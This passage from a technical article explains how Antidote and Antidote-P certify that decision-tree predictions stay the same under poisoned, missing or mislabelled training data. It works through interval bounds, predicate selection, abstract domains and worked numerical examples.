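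These looser bounds suit Bressan and colleagues' algorithm, which only has to keep each split close to the best one and rebuilds part of the tree when enough points have changed. A near-best split isn't enough for a certificate, because two predicates with almost the same score can send an input to leaves with different labels. Bressan and colleagues also point out that the best and second-best gains may differ by only about 1/N, in which case a few changes can reverse their order. Tighter score bounds can't remove this uncertainty, because the learner could actually choose either predicate.

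The practical system most similar to Antidote may be *HedgeCut* (2021), which removes people's data from trained trees on request, typically in about 100 microseconds. According to *FUTURE* (2025), a paper on the same problem, HedgeCut identifies splits that stay stable when a limited number of training points are removed. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forest via Method of Images* (2025) explains that a deletion only requires updating the stored counts for these splits. HedgeCut uses this stability to avoid retraining, whereas Antidote has to follow every split that might change.

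## How does the analysis keep every split the learner might choose?

When every split score is an interval, it may be unclear which split has the lowest score. On the 13 points with a budget of one, the published formulas give [1.5, 3.94] for x ≤ 10 and [1.43, 6.42] for x ≤ 9. Either could have the lower score, so the analysis has to keep both predicates. Keeping every predicate would be sound, but some would usually send the input to leaves with different labels, and the analysis would prove very little. Antidote therefore needs a rule that discards many predicates but never one the learner could choose.

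The rule that Drews and colleagues use starts from the upper ends of the intervals. Write lb(φ) and ub(φ) for the lower and upper ends of the interval for predicate φ. The lowest upper bound, lub, is the smallest ub of any predicate. The selection step keeps the predicates that could score at least as well as this:

Ψ = { φ : lb(φ) ≤ lub }

In the example, x ≤ 10 has the score range with the lowest upper end, so lub is 3.94. The analysis keeps x ≤ 9 because it might score as low as 1.43. It drops x ≤ 13, which can't score below 4.36, because x ≤ 10 scores lower on every possible training set.

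No rule based only on the intervals could safely discard more predicates. The lower end of a kept predicate's interval is no higher than the upper end of any other's. As far as the intervals show, the same training set might give the kept predicate its best score and every other predicate its worst, in which case the learner could choose the kept predicate. That combination may be impossible, since a single training set determines all the scores at once, but separate intervals don't record which scores can occur together.

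### Why the learner's choice always survives

Let T′ be any training set within the budget, let φ be the predicate the learner chooses on T′, and let ψ be the predicate whose upper end is lub. Then

lb(φ) ≤ score(T′, φ) ≤ score(T′, ψ) ≤ ub(ψ) = lub

The outer two inequalities hold because the intervals are sound, meaning each interval contains its predicate's actual score on T′. The middle one holds because the learner chose φ, so ψ can't have a lower score. The lower end of φ's interval is therefore at most lub, so the rule keeps φ.

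*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* gives this proof for Antidote-P. The proof depends only on sound score intervals, not on deletions, so it also works when the attacker may have relabelled points or removed honest ones.

Several predicates may share the lowest score on T′. Drews and colleagues assume that the learner may return any of them, and the proof applies to each. The rule therefore has to use ≤, because a strict inequality could discard a predicate that ties for the best score.

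### Predicates that divide only some training sets

The proof assumes that the learner could have chosen ψ on T′. But the learner considers only predicates that put at least one point on each side. Other predicates are called trivial, and deleting points can make a predicate trivial. For example, x ≤ 0 separates the point at 0 from the other twelve. If that point is missing, the learner can't choose x ≤ 0, because all the remaining points fall on the same side.

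Drews and colleagues deal with this by defining two sets of predicates:

- Φ∀ contains the predicates that are always non-trivial, meaning that they divide every training set within the budget. Each side must have more than n points of T.
- Φ∃ contains the predicates that are sometimes non-trivial, meaning that they divide at least one of these training sets. Each side must have at least one point of T.

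A threshold can divide the 13 points in 12 ways, and Φ∃ contains all of them. With a budget of one, Φ∀ contains all but x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 13, each of which isolates a single point.

If Φ∀ has any members, the analysis computes lub from Φ∀ alone, then keeps every predicate in Φ∃ whose score interval starts at or below lub. The proof holds because the learner could have chosen ψ on any T′. The candidates have to come from Φ∃ because the learner may choose a predicate that would be trivial on some other training set. The analysis doesn't need the null predicate ◇ here, since any member of Φ∀ gives the learner a way to divide the data on every T′.

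If Φ∀ is empty, the analysis keeps all of Φ∃ and adds ◇, in case some training set can't be divided at all. Often no such set exists. Suppose the data are three points at 0, 1 and 2, with a budget of one. The splits x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1 each isolate a single point, and removing that point makes the split trivial, so Φ∀ is empty. But any two of the points have different values, so the learner can always divide what remains. Adding ◇ is still sound, but the final join then includes an unnecessary copy of the undivided data.

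Φ∀ is empty whenever T has at most 2n + 1 points, because an always non-trivial predicate needs at least n + 1 points on each side. With a budget of six, this happens at the root of the 13-point example. In larger data sets, it tends to happen deep in the tree, where few points remain but the budget is unchanged. Once Φ∀ is empty, the analysis no longer uses the scores to discard predicates.

That seems avoidable, by an argument that is not in either Antidote paper. The split score is a sum of terms N − (Σcᵢ²)/N, and the concavity that gave the exact score ranges also implies that dividing a set never raises the sum. A trivial predicate scores the same as the undivided set, so it can't score lower than the predicate the learner chose. The middle inequality in the proof therefore holds even when ψ is trivial on T′. The analysis could compute lub from all of Φ∃ and still discard predicates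 when Φ∀ is empty, as long as it also added ◇.

By the same argument, a simpler rule that makes no special provision for trivial predicates can be safe, because it still keeps the learner's choice whenever the learner divides the data. Antidote-P's published selection rule makes no such provision, and neither does the version in a shorter 2023 account by Drews and colleagues, which leaves out "some corner cases" for clarity.

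### Thresholds that depend on the data

So far the list of predicates has been fixed in advance. This is realistic for yes/no features, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, but learners usually derive the thresholds for numerical features from the training data. For such features, Drews and colleagues use a version of the learner that puts a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values. On the 13 points, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 and so on up to 13.5.

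Deleting a point can create a threshold that the full data don't produce. Without the point at 4, the values 3 and 7 become neighbours and give a threshold of 5. With a budget of one, the 13 points have 23 possible thresholds, 12 from neighbouring points and 11 from pairs with one point between them. In the worst case, the number of predicates is roughly (n + 1) × |T|. For a feature with 10,000 distinct values and a budget of 50, that would be about half a million.

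Antidote avoids this growth by grouping similar thresholds into one symbolic predicate. If a and b are neighbouring values in the full data, x ≤ [a, b) stands for every predicate x ≤ τ with a ≤ τ < b. The 13 points need 12 of these ranges, whatever the budget.

No training point lies strictly between a and b, so every threshold in the range divides the training points in the same way, even after any deletions. All thresholds in a range therefore have the same split score on a given training set, and the analysis can bound it with the usual formulas. Any midpoint the learner computes on T′ lies in exactly one range, which has the same score as the learner's actual predicate. The earlier proof then shows that the selection step keeps this range.

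The input needs more care because it can lie between a and b. The test of an input value x against the range [a, b) has three possible results:

| Position of x | Result | Sides the analysis follows |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ a | True | Points up to a |
| a < x < b | Maybe | Both |
| x ≥ b | False | Points from b upwards |

When the result is "maybe", the filter restricts the data to each side of the split and joins the two restricted sets. One of these sets must cover the points that the learner keeps, so the join covers them too and the analysis stays sound.

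But it loses precision, because it doesn't record which thresholds in the range are possible. The input 5 gives "maybe" for the range [4, 7). With a budget of one, the only thresholds the learner could compute in this range are 5, 5.5 and 6, and the input satisfies x ≤ τ for all three. The analysis still follows the x > τ side. With a budget of two, x > τ is possible, since deleting the points at 3 and 4 gives a threshold of 4.5.

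A single "maybe" can prevent the analysis from certifying an input if its range survives selection. Joining the two sides of the split brings back the whole set, with a budget equal to n plus the size of the larger side. This budget is more than half the points, so a certificate is possible only if one label is overwhelmingly common. However, an input can get a "maybe" from at most one range per feature, and it gets none if its value for that feature also occurs in the training data. The problem should therefore be rarer for features with a few repeated values than for precise measurements.

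Even with ranges, the number of predicates to score grows with the number of distinct feature values. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* reports 22,100 distinct values in Adult Income, a data set about earnings, and 53 in COMPAS, one about reoffending.

### From the final pair to a certificate

The selection step completes the proof of the soundness theorem, which states that the final pair covers the points the ordinary learner would end with on any training set within the budget. For any such training set T′, the initial abstract pair covers T′ by definition. If the pair covers the learner's current set at the start of a pass, the selection step keeps the predicate the learner chooses and the filter covers the points that remain, so the new pair covers the learner's set at the start of the next pass. If the learner stops instead, the analysis has already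 sent a pair that covers the learner's current set to the final join.

It remains to read off the label. The analysis computes an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] for the share of each class i in the final pair. Class i dominates if

lᵢ > uⱼ for every other class j

If a class dominates, it has the largest share in every set the pair covers, so the learner returns that label for every training set within the budget, and Antidote issues the certificate. The tree learned from T also gives this label, because T is one of the possible training sets.

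This inequality has to be strict, since the learner may return either label when two classes are tied. Consider a final pair with five white points, three black ones and a budget of two. Deleting two white points leaves three of each, so the learner could return black, and no certificate is possible. A real implementation may break ties between labels or between predicates by a fixed rule. A certificate is valid for any such rule because it covers every choice the learner could make, but Antidote may fail to certify a prediction that would be safe under a particular rule.

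For a tree of depth one, Antidote-P finds the possible labels under each kept predicate separately. It issues a certificate only if the same label is the only one possible under every predicate.

### A proof attempt for the input 5

We now run the whole analysis on the 13 points, with a budget of one and a tree of depth one. The prediction for the input 5 is robust, so a perfect analysis would certify it. To keep the example simple, we fix the predicates in advance, with one threshold for each way of dividing the data.

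The intervals in the table are new calculations. The second column uses the published formulas with the exact class shares, as Antidote's implementation does. The third column gives the exact score ranges derived earlier.

| Predicate | Published formulas | Exact range | Points on the side of input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | [4.36, 8.94] | [5.09, 5.83] | 7 white, 5 black |
| x ≤ 1 | [4.00, 10.60] | [5.45, 6.45] | 6 white, 5 black |
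| x ≤ 2 | [3.56, 9.17] | [5.00, 6.33] | 5 white, 5 black |
| x ≤ 3 | [3.00, 8.29] | [4.44, 5.94] | 4 white, 5 black |
| x ≤ 4 | [3.57, 8.97] | [5.50, 6.40] | 4 white, 4 black |
| x ≤ 7 | [3.20, 8.51] | [5.03, 6.10] | 4 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 8 | [2.53, 7.73] | [4.33, 5.52] | 5 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 9 | [1.43, 6.42] | [3.00, 4.60] | 6 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 10 | [1.50, 3.94] | [1.75, 3.11] | 7 white, 2 black |
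| x ≤ 11 | [2.67, 5.19] | [3.11, 4.20] | 7 white, 3 black |
| x ≤ 12 | [3.60, 6.16] | [4.20, 5.09] | 7 white, 4 black |
| x ≤ 13 | [4.36, 8.94] | [5.09, 5.83] | 7 white, 5 black |

With the published formulas, lub is 3.94 and the selection step discards only x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 13. It keeps the other nine predicates, including x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 3. The predicate x ≤ 4 sends the input to a leaf with four white and four black points, where deleting a single point decides the majority. The predicate x ≤ 3 sends it to a leaf with more black points than white ones. The learner never chooses either predicate when at most one point is missing, but the intervals are too wide to show this.

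The filter then joins nine sets of points. The result contains all 13 points and has a budget of eight, although the attacker's budget was one. The analysis returns "Don't know". The proof would still fail if each predicate's leaf were checked separately, as Antidote-P does, because the leaf for x ≤ 4 alone allows both labels. Drews and colleagues introduce their method with this same input and a budget of two, but their formulas can't certify it even at a budget of one.

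With the exact ranges, lub falls to 3.11, and only x ≤ 9, x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11 survive. These are exactly the predicates that the learner could choose. The last of them survives only because the rule uses ≤, since its lower end and lub are both 28/9. The equality isn't a coincidence, because x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11 tie when the point at 11 is missing. (A program that rounds its numbers needs to be careful here, for instance by widening every interval very slightly.)

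All three remaining splits send the input left. As calculated earlier, joining their left leaves gives seven white points, three black points and a budget of three. White therefore dominates, which certifies the prediction. The proof also works with thresholds taken from the data, because the input 5 lies below all three corresponding ranges and so never gets a "maybe".

A repair that needs less computation almost works. It computes p(1 − p) exactly but still lets size and impurity vary independently. The upper end for x ≤ 10 is then 3.38, low enough to discard every predicate that sends the input to the right. But x ≤ 8 also survives, with a lower end of 3.27, and including its smaller leaf raises the joined budget from three to four. Deleting four white points leaves three of each colour, so the proof fails on a tie. Checking the leaves separately would succeed here, since white leads by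 at least three points in each and the budget is only one.

At a budget of two deletions, the version that joins everything can't complete the proof even with exact ranges. Those ranges leave the five predicates from x ≤ 8 to x ≤ 12, each of which can tie for the best score after some pair of deletions. White leads by at least three points in all five leaves, so no two deletions can change the majority in any of them. But the join produces seven white points, four black ones and a budget of six, which is far too large for a certificate. The selection step is correct here, and the proof fails only because the analysis merges the five leaves into one pair.

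## Where is precision lost, and what does the disjunctive domain recover?

Drews and colleagues give an example of how much precision a join can lose. They take the nine points that satisfy x ≤ 10, seven white and two black, with a budget of one. The input is 4, and the selection step has returned the predicates x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4. (They picked these two for illustration. With at most one of the nine points missing, the learner would actually choose x ≤ 0 or x ≤ 4.)

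The input fails x ≤ 3, so under that predicate the filter keeps the points at 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Under x ≤ 4, which the input satisfies, it keeps the points from 0 to 4. The two sets share only the point at 4, so their union is all nine points. Each set lacks four of the nine and may lose one more, so the joined budget is five. Filtering has therefore left the same nine points and raised the budget from one to five.

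The exact formula for class shares gives these intervals:

| Abstract training set | Budget | White's share | Black's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter: 7 white, 2 black | 1 | [0.75, 0.875] | [0.125, 0.25] |
| Kept under x ≤ 3: 4 white, 1 black | 1 | [0.75, 1] | [0, 0.25] |
| Kept under x ≤ 4: 3 white, 2 black | 1 | [0.5, 0.75] | [0.25, 0.5] |
| After the join: 7 white, 2 black | 5 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] |

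The joined intervals are wide, but they are the narrowest that enclose the two rows above them. (The simpler formula would put white's lower bound at 2/9.) If the tree stopped at this level, the join would do no harm, because one deletion can already produce a tie in the leaf for x ≤ 4.

The harm comes at the next level, where no predicate is certain to divide the nine points given a budget of five, so the selection step keeps every predicate that might. Some of these predicates leave only five points on the input's side of the split, and all five could be missing. The next join returns nine points with a budget of nine, which covers every subset of those points, including the empty set.

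### What a join costs the final vote

The join formula implies a simple rule for two classes. This rule and the worked numbers for the input 5 in the rest of the section are new derivations from the published definitions. They use the exact class shares and a fixed list of thresholds, as before.

Suppose the tree labels the input white. Define a pair's margin as white's lead over black minus the budget, so white is certain to win when the margin is positive. When two pairs join, each margin falls by two for every black point that only the other pair contains, and the joined margin is the smaller result. Each such point lowers white's lead by one and raises the budget by one, because the joined pair must also cover the first pair's training sets, which all lack it. An extra white point raises both the lead and the budget by one, so it doesn't change the margin.

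With more than two pairs, each pair's margin falls by two for every black point in the union that the pair lacks. In the failed proof at a budget of two, the leaf for x ≤ 8 has five white points and two black ones, which gives a margin of one. The union also contains the black points at 11 and 12, so the margin falls to −3 and the certificate is lost.

### Keeping the cases apart

The disjunctive domain avoids joining training sets. Its abstract state is a list of cases, each with its own abstract training set and its own set of candidate predicates:

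{ (⟨T₁, n₁⟩, Ψ₁), (⟨T₂, n₂⟩, Ψ₂), … }

The analysis joins two lists by putting all their cases into one. It applies every other operation to each case separately, and it issues a certificate if the same label dominates in every final case. With exact score ranges, this completes the proof for input 5 at a budget of two, because white dominates in all five leaves that the input might reach.

The drawback of the disjunctive domain is that its list of cases can grow long. If each case keeps k predicates at every level, a tree of depth d produces kᵈ cases. Three predicates per level give 81 cases at depth four, and 30 give 810,000. A threshold range that evaluates to "maybe" on the input counts twice, and branches that stop early add further cases. Drews and colleagues warn that the number of abstract training sets may grow exponentially in larger trees.

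The input 5 shows both the benefit and the cost at depth two, with a budget of one and exact score ranges. Three predicates survive at the first level, and each leads to a separate case:

| First predicate | Points kept | Predicates that survive next | White's smallest lead in any final leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 9 | 6 white, 2 black | 7 | 2 |
| x ≤ 10 | 7 white, 2 black | 8 | 2 |
| x ≤ 11 | 7 white, 3 black | 9 | 2 |

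That makes 24 final cases. White leads by at least two in all of them, and the budget is only one, so the prediction is robust. The box domain can't prove this. It starts the second level with ten points and a budget of three, and finishes with the same ten points and a budget of eight.

The selection step discards nine of the twelve predicates at the first level and none at the second. The second-level sets have eight to ten points, compared with 13 at the first level, so a single deletion can change the scores more. The score intervals are therefore wider and all overlap, so the list tends to grow faster with each level.

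### The losses that remain

Keeping the cases apart removes only the imprecision that comes from joins. For the input 5 and a tree of depth one, the remaining gap is easy to measure:

| Method | Largest budget proved safe |
|---|---|
| Published score intervals, either domain | 0 |
| Exact score ranges, box domain | 1 |
| Exact score ranges, disjunctive domain | 2 |
| Checking every training set | 3 |

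In the first row, the score intervals are too loose to rule out the split x ≤ 4 at a budget of one. No class is certain to win in that split's leaf, even when the split is treated as a separate case.

At a budget of three, exact ranges aren't enough either. The learner labels the input white on all 378 possible training sets, but the selection step keeps nine predicates, and the learner could choose all but one of them. The exception, x ≤ 3, sends the input to a leaf with a black majority.

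The selection step keeps the predicate x ≤ 3 because the analysis compares scores from different training sets, as if a different attacker acted on each predicate. The lowest possible score for x ≤ 3 is 2.86, when the black point at 0 and two of the white points from 7 to 10 are missing. That is lower than the highest possible score for x ≤ 10, which is 3.11, when nothing is missing. But when x ≤ 3 scores 2.86, x ≤ 10 scores 1.67, and x ≤ 10 beats x ≤ 3 by at least 0.5 on every one of the 378 sets.

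Bounding the difference between two predicates' scores on the same training set would solve this. Two predicates divide the data into at most four regions, so with two classes the difference depends on how many points are missing from each of eight groups. Checking every combination of these counts is easy for three deletions, but a budget of 64 allows up to 12 billion combinations for each pair of predicates. A practical tool would therefore need a formula for the bound or a good approximation to it.

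Even without x ≤ 3, the proof at a budget of three would fail, because the filter lets the attacker use the same deletions twice. For example, x ≤ 12 ties with x ≤ 10 only if the black points at 11 and 12 are both missing. The attacker then has one deletion left, which is too few to overturn the leaf's majority of seven white points to two black. But the filter restores the points at 11 and 12 and allows three new deletions. White now leads by seven to four, so three deletions can produce a tie. Five of the eight predicates that the learner could actually choose fail in this way.

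Subtracting the necessary deletions from the budget, as the analysis already does for pure sets, would help here. For example, x ≤ 7 can be chosen only if the white points at 8, 9 and 10 are all missing, and those deletions use up the budget before the vote.

In a deeper tree, the analysis allows the whole budget again at every level. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* gives the example of a first split that halves the data, so that a bias of 0.1% can become 0.2% of one half. A real attacker could achieve this too. The analysis loses precision only when the attacker has to use part of the budget elsewhere to get that first split, because it still allows the full budget in the half that the input reaches.

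Antidote-P uses the disjunctive domain, so joins can't explain why its certification rates fall with depth. On the Drug Consumption data set, with up to 0.1% of the labels wrong, it certifies 94.5% of test inputs at depth one, 83.8% at depth two and 8.5% at depth three. Some of that fall may reflect predictions that really are fragile, but the rates alone don't show how much.

### What the extra precision costs in practice

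In their 2020 evaluation, Drews and colleagues compared the two domains on a black-and-white version of the MNIST ones and sevens, where each predicate tests a single pixel. They tried to certify 100 test images. These are the results at depth three with a budget of 64:

| Domain | Inputs certified | Run time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 15 | 0.7 s | 150 MB |
| Disjunctive | 52 | 32 s | 1,650 MB |

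The disjunctive domain certifies more than three times as many inputs as the box domain, so at least 37 of the box domain's failures are robust predictions. However, the disjunctive domain takes about 46 times as long and uses 11 times the memory.

The disjunctive domain's running time rises sharply after depth two. It takes 0.3 seconds at depth one, 0.5 at depth two, 32 at depth three and 933 at depth four. This is probably because few predicates survive while a case still contains thousands of images, whereas deeper cases have fewer images and the same budget, so more predicates survive and the number of cases multiplies.

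At depth four with a budget of 128, only the box domain finds a proof, because the disjunctive domain runs out of time or memory. With unlimited resources, the disjunctive domain would prove everything that the box domain proves, since each separate case covers no more training sets than the joined pair does. For their overall results, Drews and colleagues count an input as certified if either domain succeeds, as if a user had run both in parallel. They allow each attempt one hour.

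The budget matters as much as the depth. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* reports the cost of analysing one test input from the Adult Income data set at depth two, when some of the 32,561 training labels may be wrong:

| Share of labels that may be wrong | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6 s | 0.01 GB |
| 0.2% | 73.9 s | 0.8 GB |
| 0.4% | 810 s | 9.7 GB |
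| 0.6% | 5,200 s | 60 GB |

A sixfold increase in the budget makes the analysis almost 9,000 times slower. The paper describes this growth as exponential, though it can't continue forever at a fixed depth. With about 22,100 predicates, a tree of depth two can produce at most about 490 million combinations. That limit helps little in practice, because the experiments had at most 96 GB of memory and some ran out. Analyzing a test input from the other data sets, which have far fewer predicates, typically takes less than a tenth of a second.

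Much of the memory use seems avoidable. The cases never interact, so a program could follow one to its leaves before starting the next. It would then need to store only the unfinished cases along the current path, and it could stop as soon as one leaf failed to guarantee the expected label. A successful proof would still require visiting every case, so this would reduce memory use much more than running time.

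### Merging some cases but not others

Drews and colleagues propose a compromise between the two domains that joins some cases and keeps others separate. No later tool appears to have implemented it.

Choosing which cases to join is the hard part. Identical cases are easy to join. In the depth-two example, several of the 24 final cases contain the same points with the same budget, and removing the repeats leaves 19. Joining two cases that contain exactly the same black points doesn't reduce the smaller margin, so the margin rule allows these joins too. They bring the number down to five, which is still enough to prove that white wins.

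But joining cases at the end saves almost no work, because the analysis has already built them and can check each vote quickly. A join saves substantial work only if it happens before a further split, and the margin rule is unreliable there. After the first level, the cases for x ≤ 9 and x ≤ 10 contain the same two black points. Joining them gives seven white points, two black ones and a budget of two deletions, with the same margin as the x ≤ 9 case alone. At the second level, however, x ≤ 7 leaves the input with four white points and two black ones, so two deletions can produce a tie and the proof fails. The join added only one deletion to the budget, but that deletion is available in every smaller set that follows.

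Joins may lose less precision on large data sets. Two neighbouring thresholds might split several thousand points in nearly the same way, and joining their cases would then add only a few points to the budget. Adult Income, with its thousands of distinct values, looks like a good candidate for this effect. The pixel data look less promising, since predicates on different pixels can keep very different sets of images.

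The other possible improvement is a relational domain, which records how quantities depend on each other. It would not make class shares more precise, because the exact formula already accounts for the link between numerator and denominator. It could help more by recording which deletions are needed for each predicate to be chosen, since that would address both the comparison of scores from different training sets and the repeated use of the budget. No published version of Antidote appears to use such a domain.

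## How are added points and flipped labels handled?

So far the attacker has only added points, so deleting the right ones would restore the clean data. But an attacker could also remove honest points or change labels, and people can do the same damage without meaning to. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* gives the examples of a survey that skips low-income neighbourhoods and of loan officers whose prejudice led them to reject people they should have approved. Its tool, Antidote-P, lets the user describe what may be wrong with the data, then tries to prove that a prediction would be the same without those errors.

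The paper calls such a description a bias model. A bias model B maps the data set T to a collection B(T) of every data set that could have existed without the bias. T always belongs to B(T), and a prediction is robust if the learner gives the same label whichever member of B(T) it is trained on. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, later studied the same question in a general framework for unreliable data.

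### Three basic bias models

Antidote-P builds every description from three basic models:

- **Missing data**, MISSₘ: T may lack up to m points, so B(T) contains every set made by adding at most m points to T.
- **Label flipping**, FLIPₗ: up to l points in T may have the wrong label, so B(T) contains every set made by changing at most l labels.
- **Fake data**, FAKEₖ: up to k points in T may not belong there, so B(T) contains every set made by removing at most k points. This is Δₖ(T), the collection that Antidote analyses.

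The terms "missing data" and "fake data" describe what is wrong with T. The analysis has to consider every way of repairing T, so it adds points for missing data and removes points for fake data.

The paper's example has nine job applicants with test scores. Those who scored 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8 are labeled "reject", and those who scored 5, 6, 7 and 9 are labeled "hire". The best single predicate is score ≤ 3, with a split score of 1.6. All four applicants who satisfy it are labeled "reject", and four of the other five are labeled "hire", so the tree predicts "hire" for anyone who scores above 3.

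With a budget of one, label flipping allows ten data sets, counting the original and one for each label that might be wrong. Fake data also allows ten. Missing data allows infinitely many if a score can be any real number, because the missing applicant could have had any score. Even with yes/no features, the paper puts the number at more than 10³⁰⁵⁸ for the black-and-white images of ones and sevens when up to 0.1% of the images are missing.

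It is impossible to retrain on infinitely many data sets. But a class's share depends only on how many points have each label, so most of these data sets are interchangeable when computing it. For example, adding one missing applicant changes the share of hires from 4/9 to either 5/10 or 4/10, whatever that applicant's score was.

### The best and worst case for each class

Suppose c of the N points belong to a class. The analysis bounds that class's share by finding which changes lower it most and which raise it most.

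When data is missing, a class's share of the training set is lowest if all m missing points belong to other classes and highest if they all belong to that class. When labels are flipped, the share is lowest if all the wrong labels are in that class and highest if they are all in other classes. The number of flips can't exceed the number of points available to flip. For fake data, the bounds are the exact ones from the earlier analysis of deletions.

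| Bias model | Lowest share | Highest share | Share of hires, budget one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | c / (N + m) | (c + m) / (N + m) | [4/10, 5/10] |
| Label flipping | (c − min(l, c)) / N | (c + min(l, N − c)) / N | [3/9, 5/9] |
| Fake data | (c − min(k, c)) / (N − min(k, c)) | c / (N − min(k, N − c)) | [3/8, 4/8] |

(The paper prints [4/10, 6/10] and [4/9, 6/9] for the first two examples, but its formulas give the values above for four hires out of nine.)

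Some data set allowed by the model attains each bound, so no narrower interval would be sound. The bounds also imply that one class is certain to beat another in the final vote if its lead is more than m under missing data, more than k under fake data, or more than 2l under label flipping. A flip can change the lead by two because it takes a vote from one class and gives it to the other, which helps explain why Antidote-P certifies fewer inputs under label flipping than under missing data. In the group with scores above 3, hires lead by four to one. That lead holds with two missing points or two fake ones, but with only one flipped label.

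### Limiting the bias to one group

Often the user suspects a problem with only part of the data. A company might believe that managers gave some women unfairly negative evaluations but have no reason to doubt the men's evaluations. Antidote-P handles this with targeted models, which require every affected point to satisfy a condition g. In MISSᵍ, for example, every added point must satisfy g.

For label flipping, the analysis counts the points in each class that satisfy g and uses those counts as the limits on flips. In the hiring example, suppose that at most one Black applicant was wrongly rejected. Only the applicants with scores of 1 and 8 are Black and have the label "reject", so there are only three possible data sets: the original and one for each possible correction. The share of hires in the full data is now in [4/9, 5/9]. The lower end rises from 3/9 because this model doesn't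 allow for a wrongful hire.

For missing data, a condition on features alone doesn't change the share bounds. If the missing points are all women, they could still all have the same label. The bounds tighten if the condition also fixes the label. If only hires can be missing, the share of hires can't fall below its current value.

A targeted model is easier to certify against because it allows fewer data sets, but it relies on stronger assumptions. If the managers also treated some men unfairly, a certificate that covers only changes to women's labels may not hold.

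### Combining several kinds of bias

A user may suspect several problems at once, such as unfair evaluations for some women and missing records for some Black men. A composite model handles this by applying several basic models in turn, and their order can matter. Suppose one woman with a positive label may be missing, and one woman's label may be wrong. Adding the missing woman and then flipping her label produces a data set with an extra woman whose label is negative. If the flip comes first, it can't affect her because she isn't in the data yet.

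Antidote-P always adds points first, then flips labels, then removes points. The paper proves that this order can produce every data set that any other order could. A point must be in the data before it can be relabeled or removed, and it can't be relabeled after it is removed. So any useful sequence of changes to a single point follows this order, though it may skip steps.

The share bounds for a composite model combine the earlier ones. For a class with c of the N points, they are

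lowest share = (c − l₁ − k₁) / (N − k₁ + m)

highest share = (c + l₂ + m) / (N − k₂ + m)

with any result below 0 or above 1 replaced by that limit. Here l₁ and k₁ are the most points of the class that the model could relabel and remove, and l₂ and k₂ are the corresponding numbers for the other classes. With two classes and no targeting, these bounds show that a class is certain to win if its lead exceeds m + 2l + k.

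The bounds are sound but can be loose, because the formula may count the same point twice. Suppose that up to two rejections of Black applicants are wrong and up to two records of such rejections are fake. Only the applicants with scores of 1 and 8 qualify for either change. The share of rejections is lowest if both labels are wrong, which leaves three rejections out of nine, or 1/3. The formula flips both labels and also removes both records, which gives (5 − 2 − 2) / (9 − 2), or 1/7. (The paper illustrates the looseness with another example, but the formula above is exact there. The loose value comes from cruder counts in the soundness proof.)

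The analysis also loses precision when a composite model contains several components of the same type. It adds their budgets together and lets the total apply to any point that satisfies at least one of the conditions. For example, if up to two women's labels and up to three men's labels may be wrong, the analysis allows for up to five wrong labels, even if all five are women's. This is sound because the larger model includes every data set the original did.

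### What changes in the rest of the analysis

Most of the remaining steps are the same as in Antidote, but the analysis needs new rules for splitting the data and for the size of each side.

As before, each side of a predicate φ gets the full budget. For missing data, the analysis also changes the condition on added points from g to "g and φ", since a point that fails φ would have gone to the other side. If only women's records are missing and φ tests gender, no points can be missing from the men's side. The published share formula doesn't use this fact and still allows for m additions there, so it is sound but looser than necessary. The label-flipping formula counts the eligible points on each side, so such a split does make it tighter.

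The size of a set lies in [N − k, N] for fake data, as in Antidote, and in [N, N + m] for missing data. It is exactly N for label flipping and lies in [N − k, N + m] for a composite model.

These ranges cause the same loss of precision as before. For the predicate score ≤ 3 with one missing applicant, the published formulas give a split score between 1.11 and 5.33, while the true range is 1.6 to 3.2. Adding a point can never lower a split score, so the exact lower bound for missing data is the score on the original data (here 1.6), which takes no extra work to compute.

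The paper sets out the analysis for a tree of depth one and applies it recursively for deeper trees. It doesn't discuss how the learner's purity test should change when data may be missing. Deleting points from a set with only one label leaves it pure, so Antidote can safely stop. But if data may be missing, the set may lack a point with a different label that would have made the learner keep splitting, so a sound analysis must cover that case too.

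### A certificate for one applicant

The tree learned from the original data recommends hiring a new Black applicant with a score of 7. We still assume that at most one Black applicant in that data was wrongly rejected.

The table gives each predicate's interval under the published formulas and its true range over the three possible data sets. These calculations are new and cover only predicates that test the score.

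| Predicate | Published formulas | True range | Original labels on the side of score 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| score ≤ 0 | [3.00, 5.00] | [3.75, 4.00] | 4 hire, 4 reject |
| score ≤ 1 | [2.29, 6.29] | [2.86, 4.43] | 4 hire, 3 reject |
| score ≤ 2 | [1.33, 5.33] | [1.67, 4.00] | 4 hire, 2 reject |
| score ≤ 3 | [0.00, 4.00] | [0.00, 3.10] | 4 hire, 1 reject |
| score ≤ 5 | [1.20, 5.20] | [1.60, 3.90] | 3 hire, 1 reject |
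| score ≤ 6 | [2.00, 6.00] | [2.67, 4.33] | 2 hire, 1 reject |
| score ≤ 7 | [2.57, 6.57] | [3.43, 4.43] | 3 hire, 4 reject |
| score ≤ 8 | [3.00, 5.00] | [3.75, 4.00] | 3 hire, 5 reject |

The learner chooses score ≤ 3 on all three data sets. On the applicant's side of that split, the share of hires is in [0.8, 1] and the share of rejections is in [0, 0.2], so "hire" is certain to be the majority label. The paper reports that the selection step returns only this predicate, so the analysis certifies the applicant.

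But under the published formulas, the selection step keeps all eight predicates, because the lowest upper end in the table is 4 and every interval starts below that. The vote could be tied under score ≤ 0, and the original labels favour rejection under score ≤ 7 and score ≤ 8. Applied strictly, the formulas therefore return "Don't know".

The repair described earlier for deletions, computing p(1 − p) exactly, restores the certificate. It is more effective for label flips than for deletions because flips don't change the size of either side. The upper end for score ≤ 3 falls to 3.1, which eliminates the three troublesome predicates. The selection step still keeps five, but hires are the majority on the applicant's side of each, and correcting a wrongful rejection could only increase that majority. The analysis can then certify "hire" without identifying which predicate the learner would choose.

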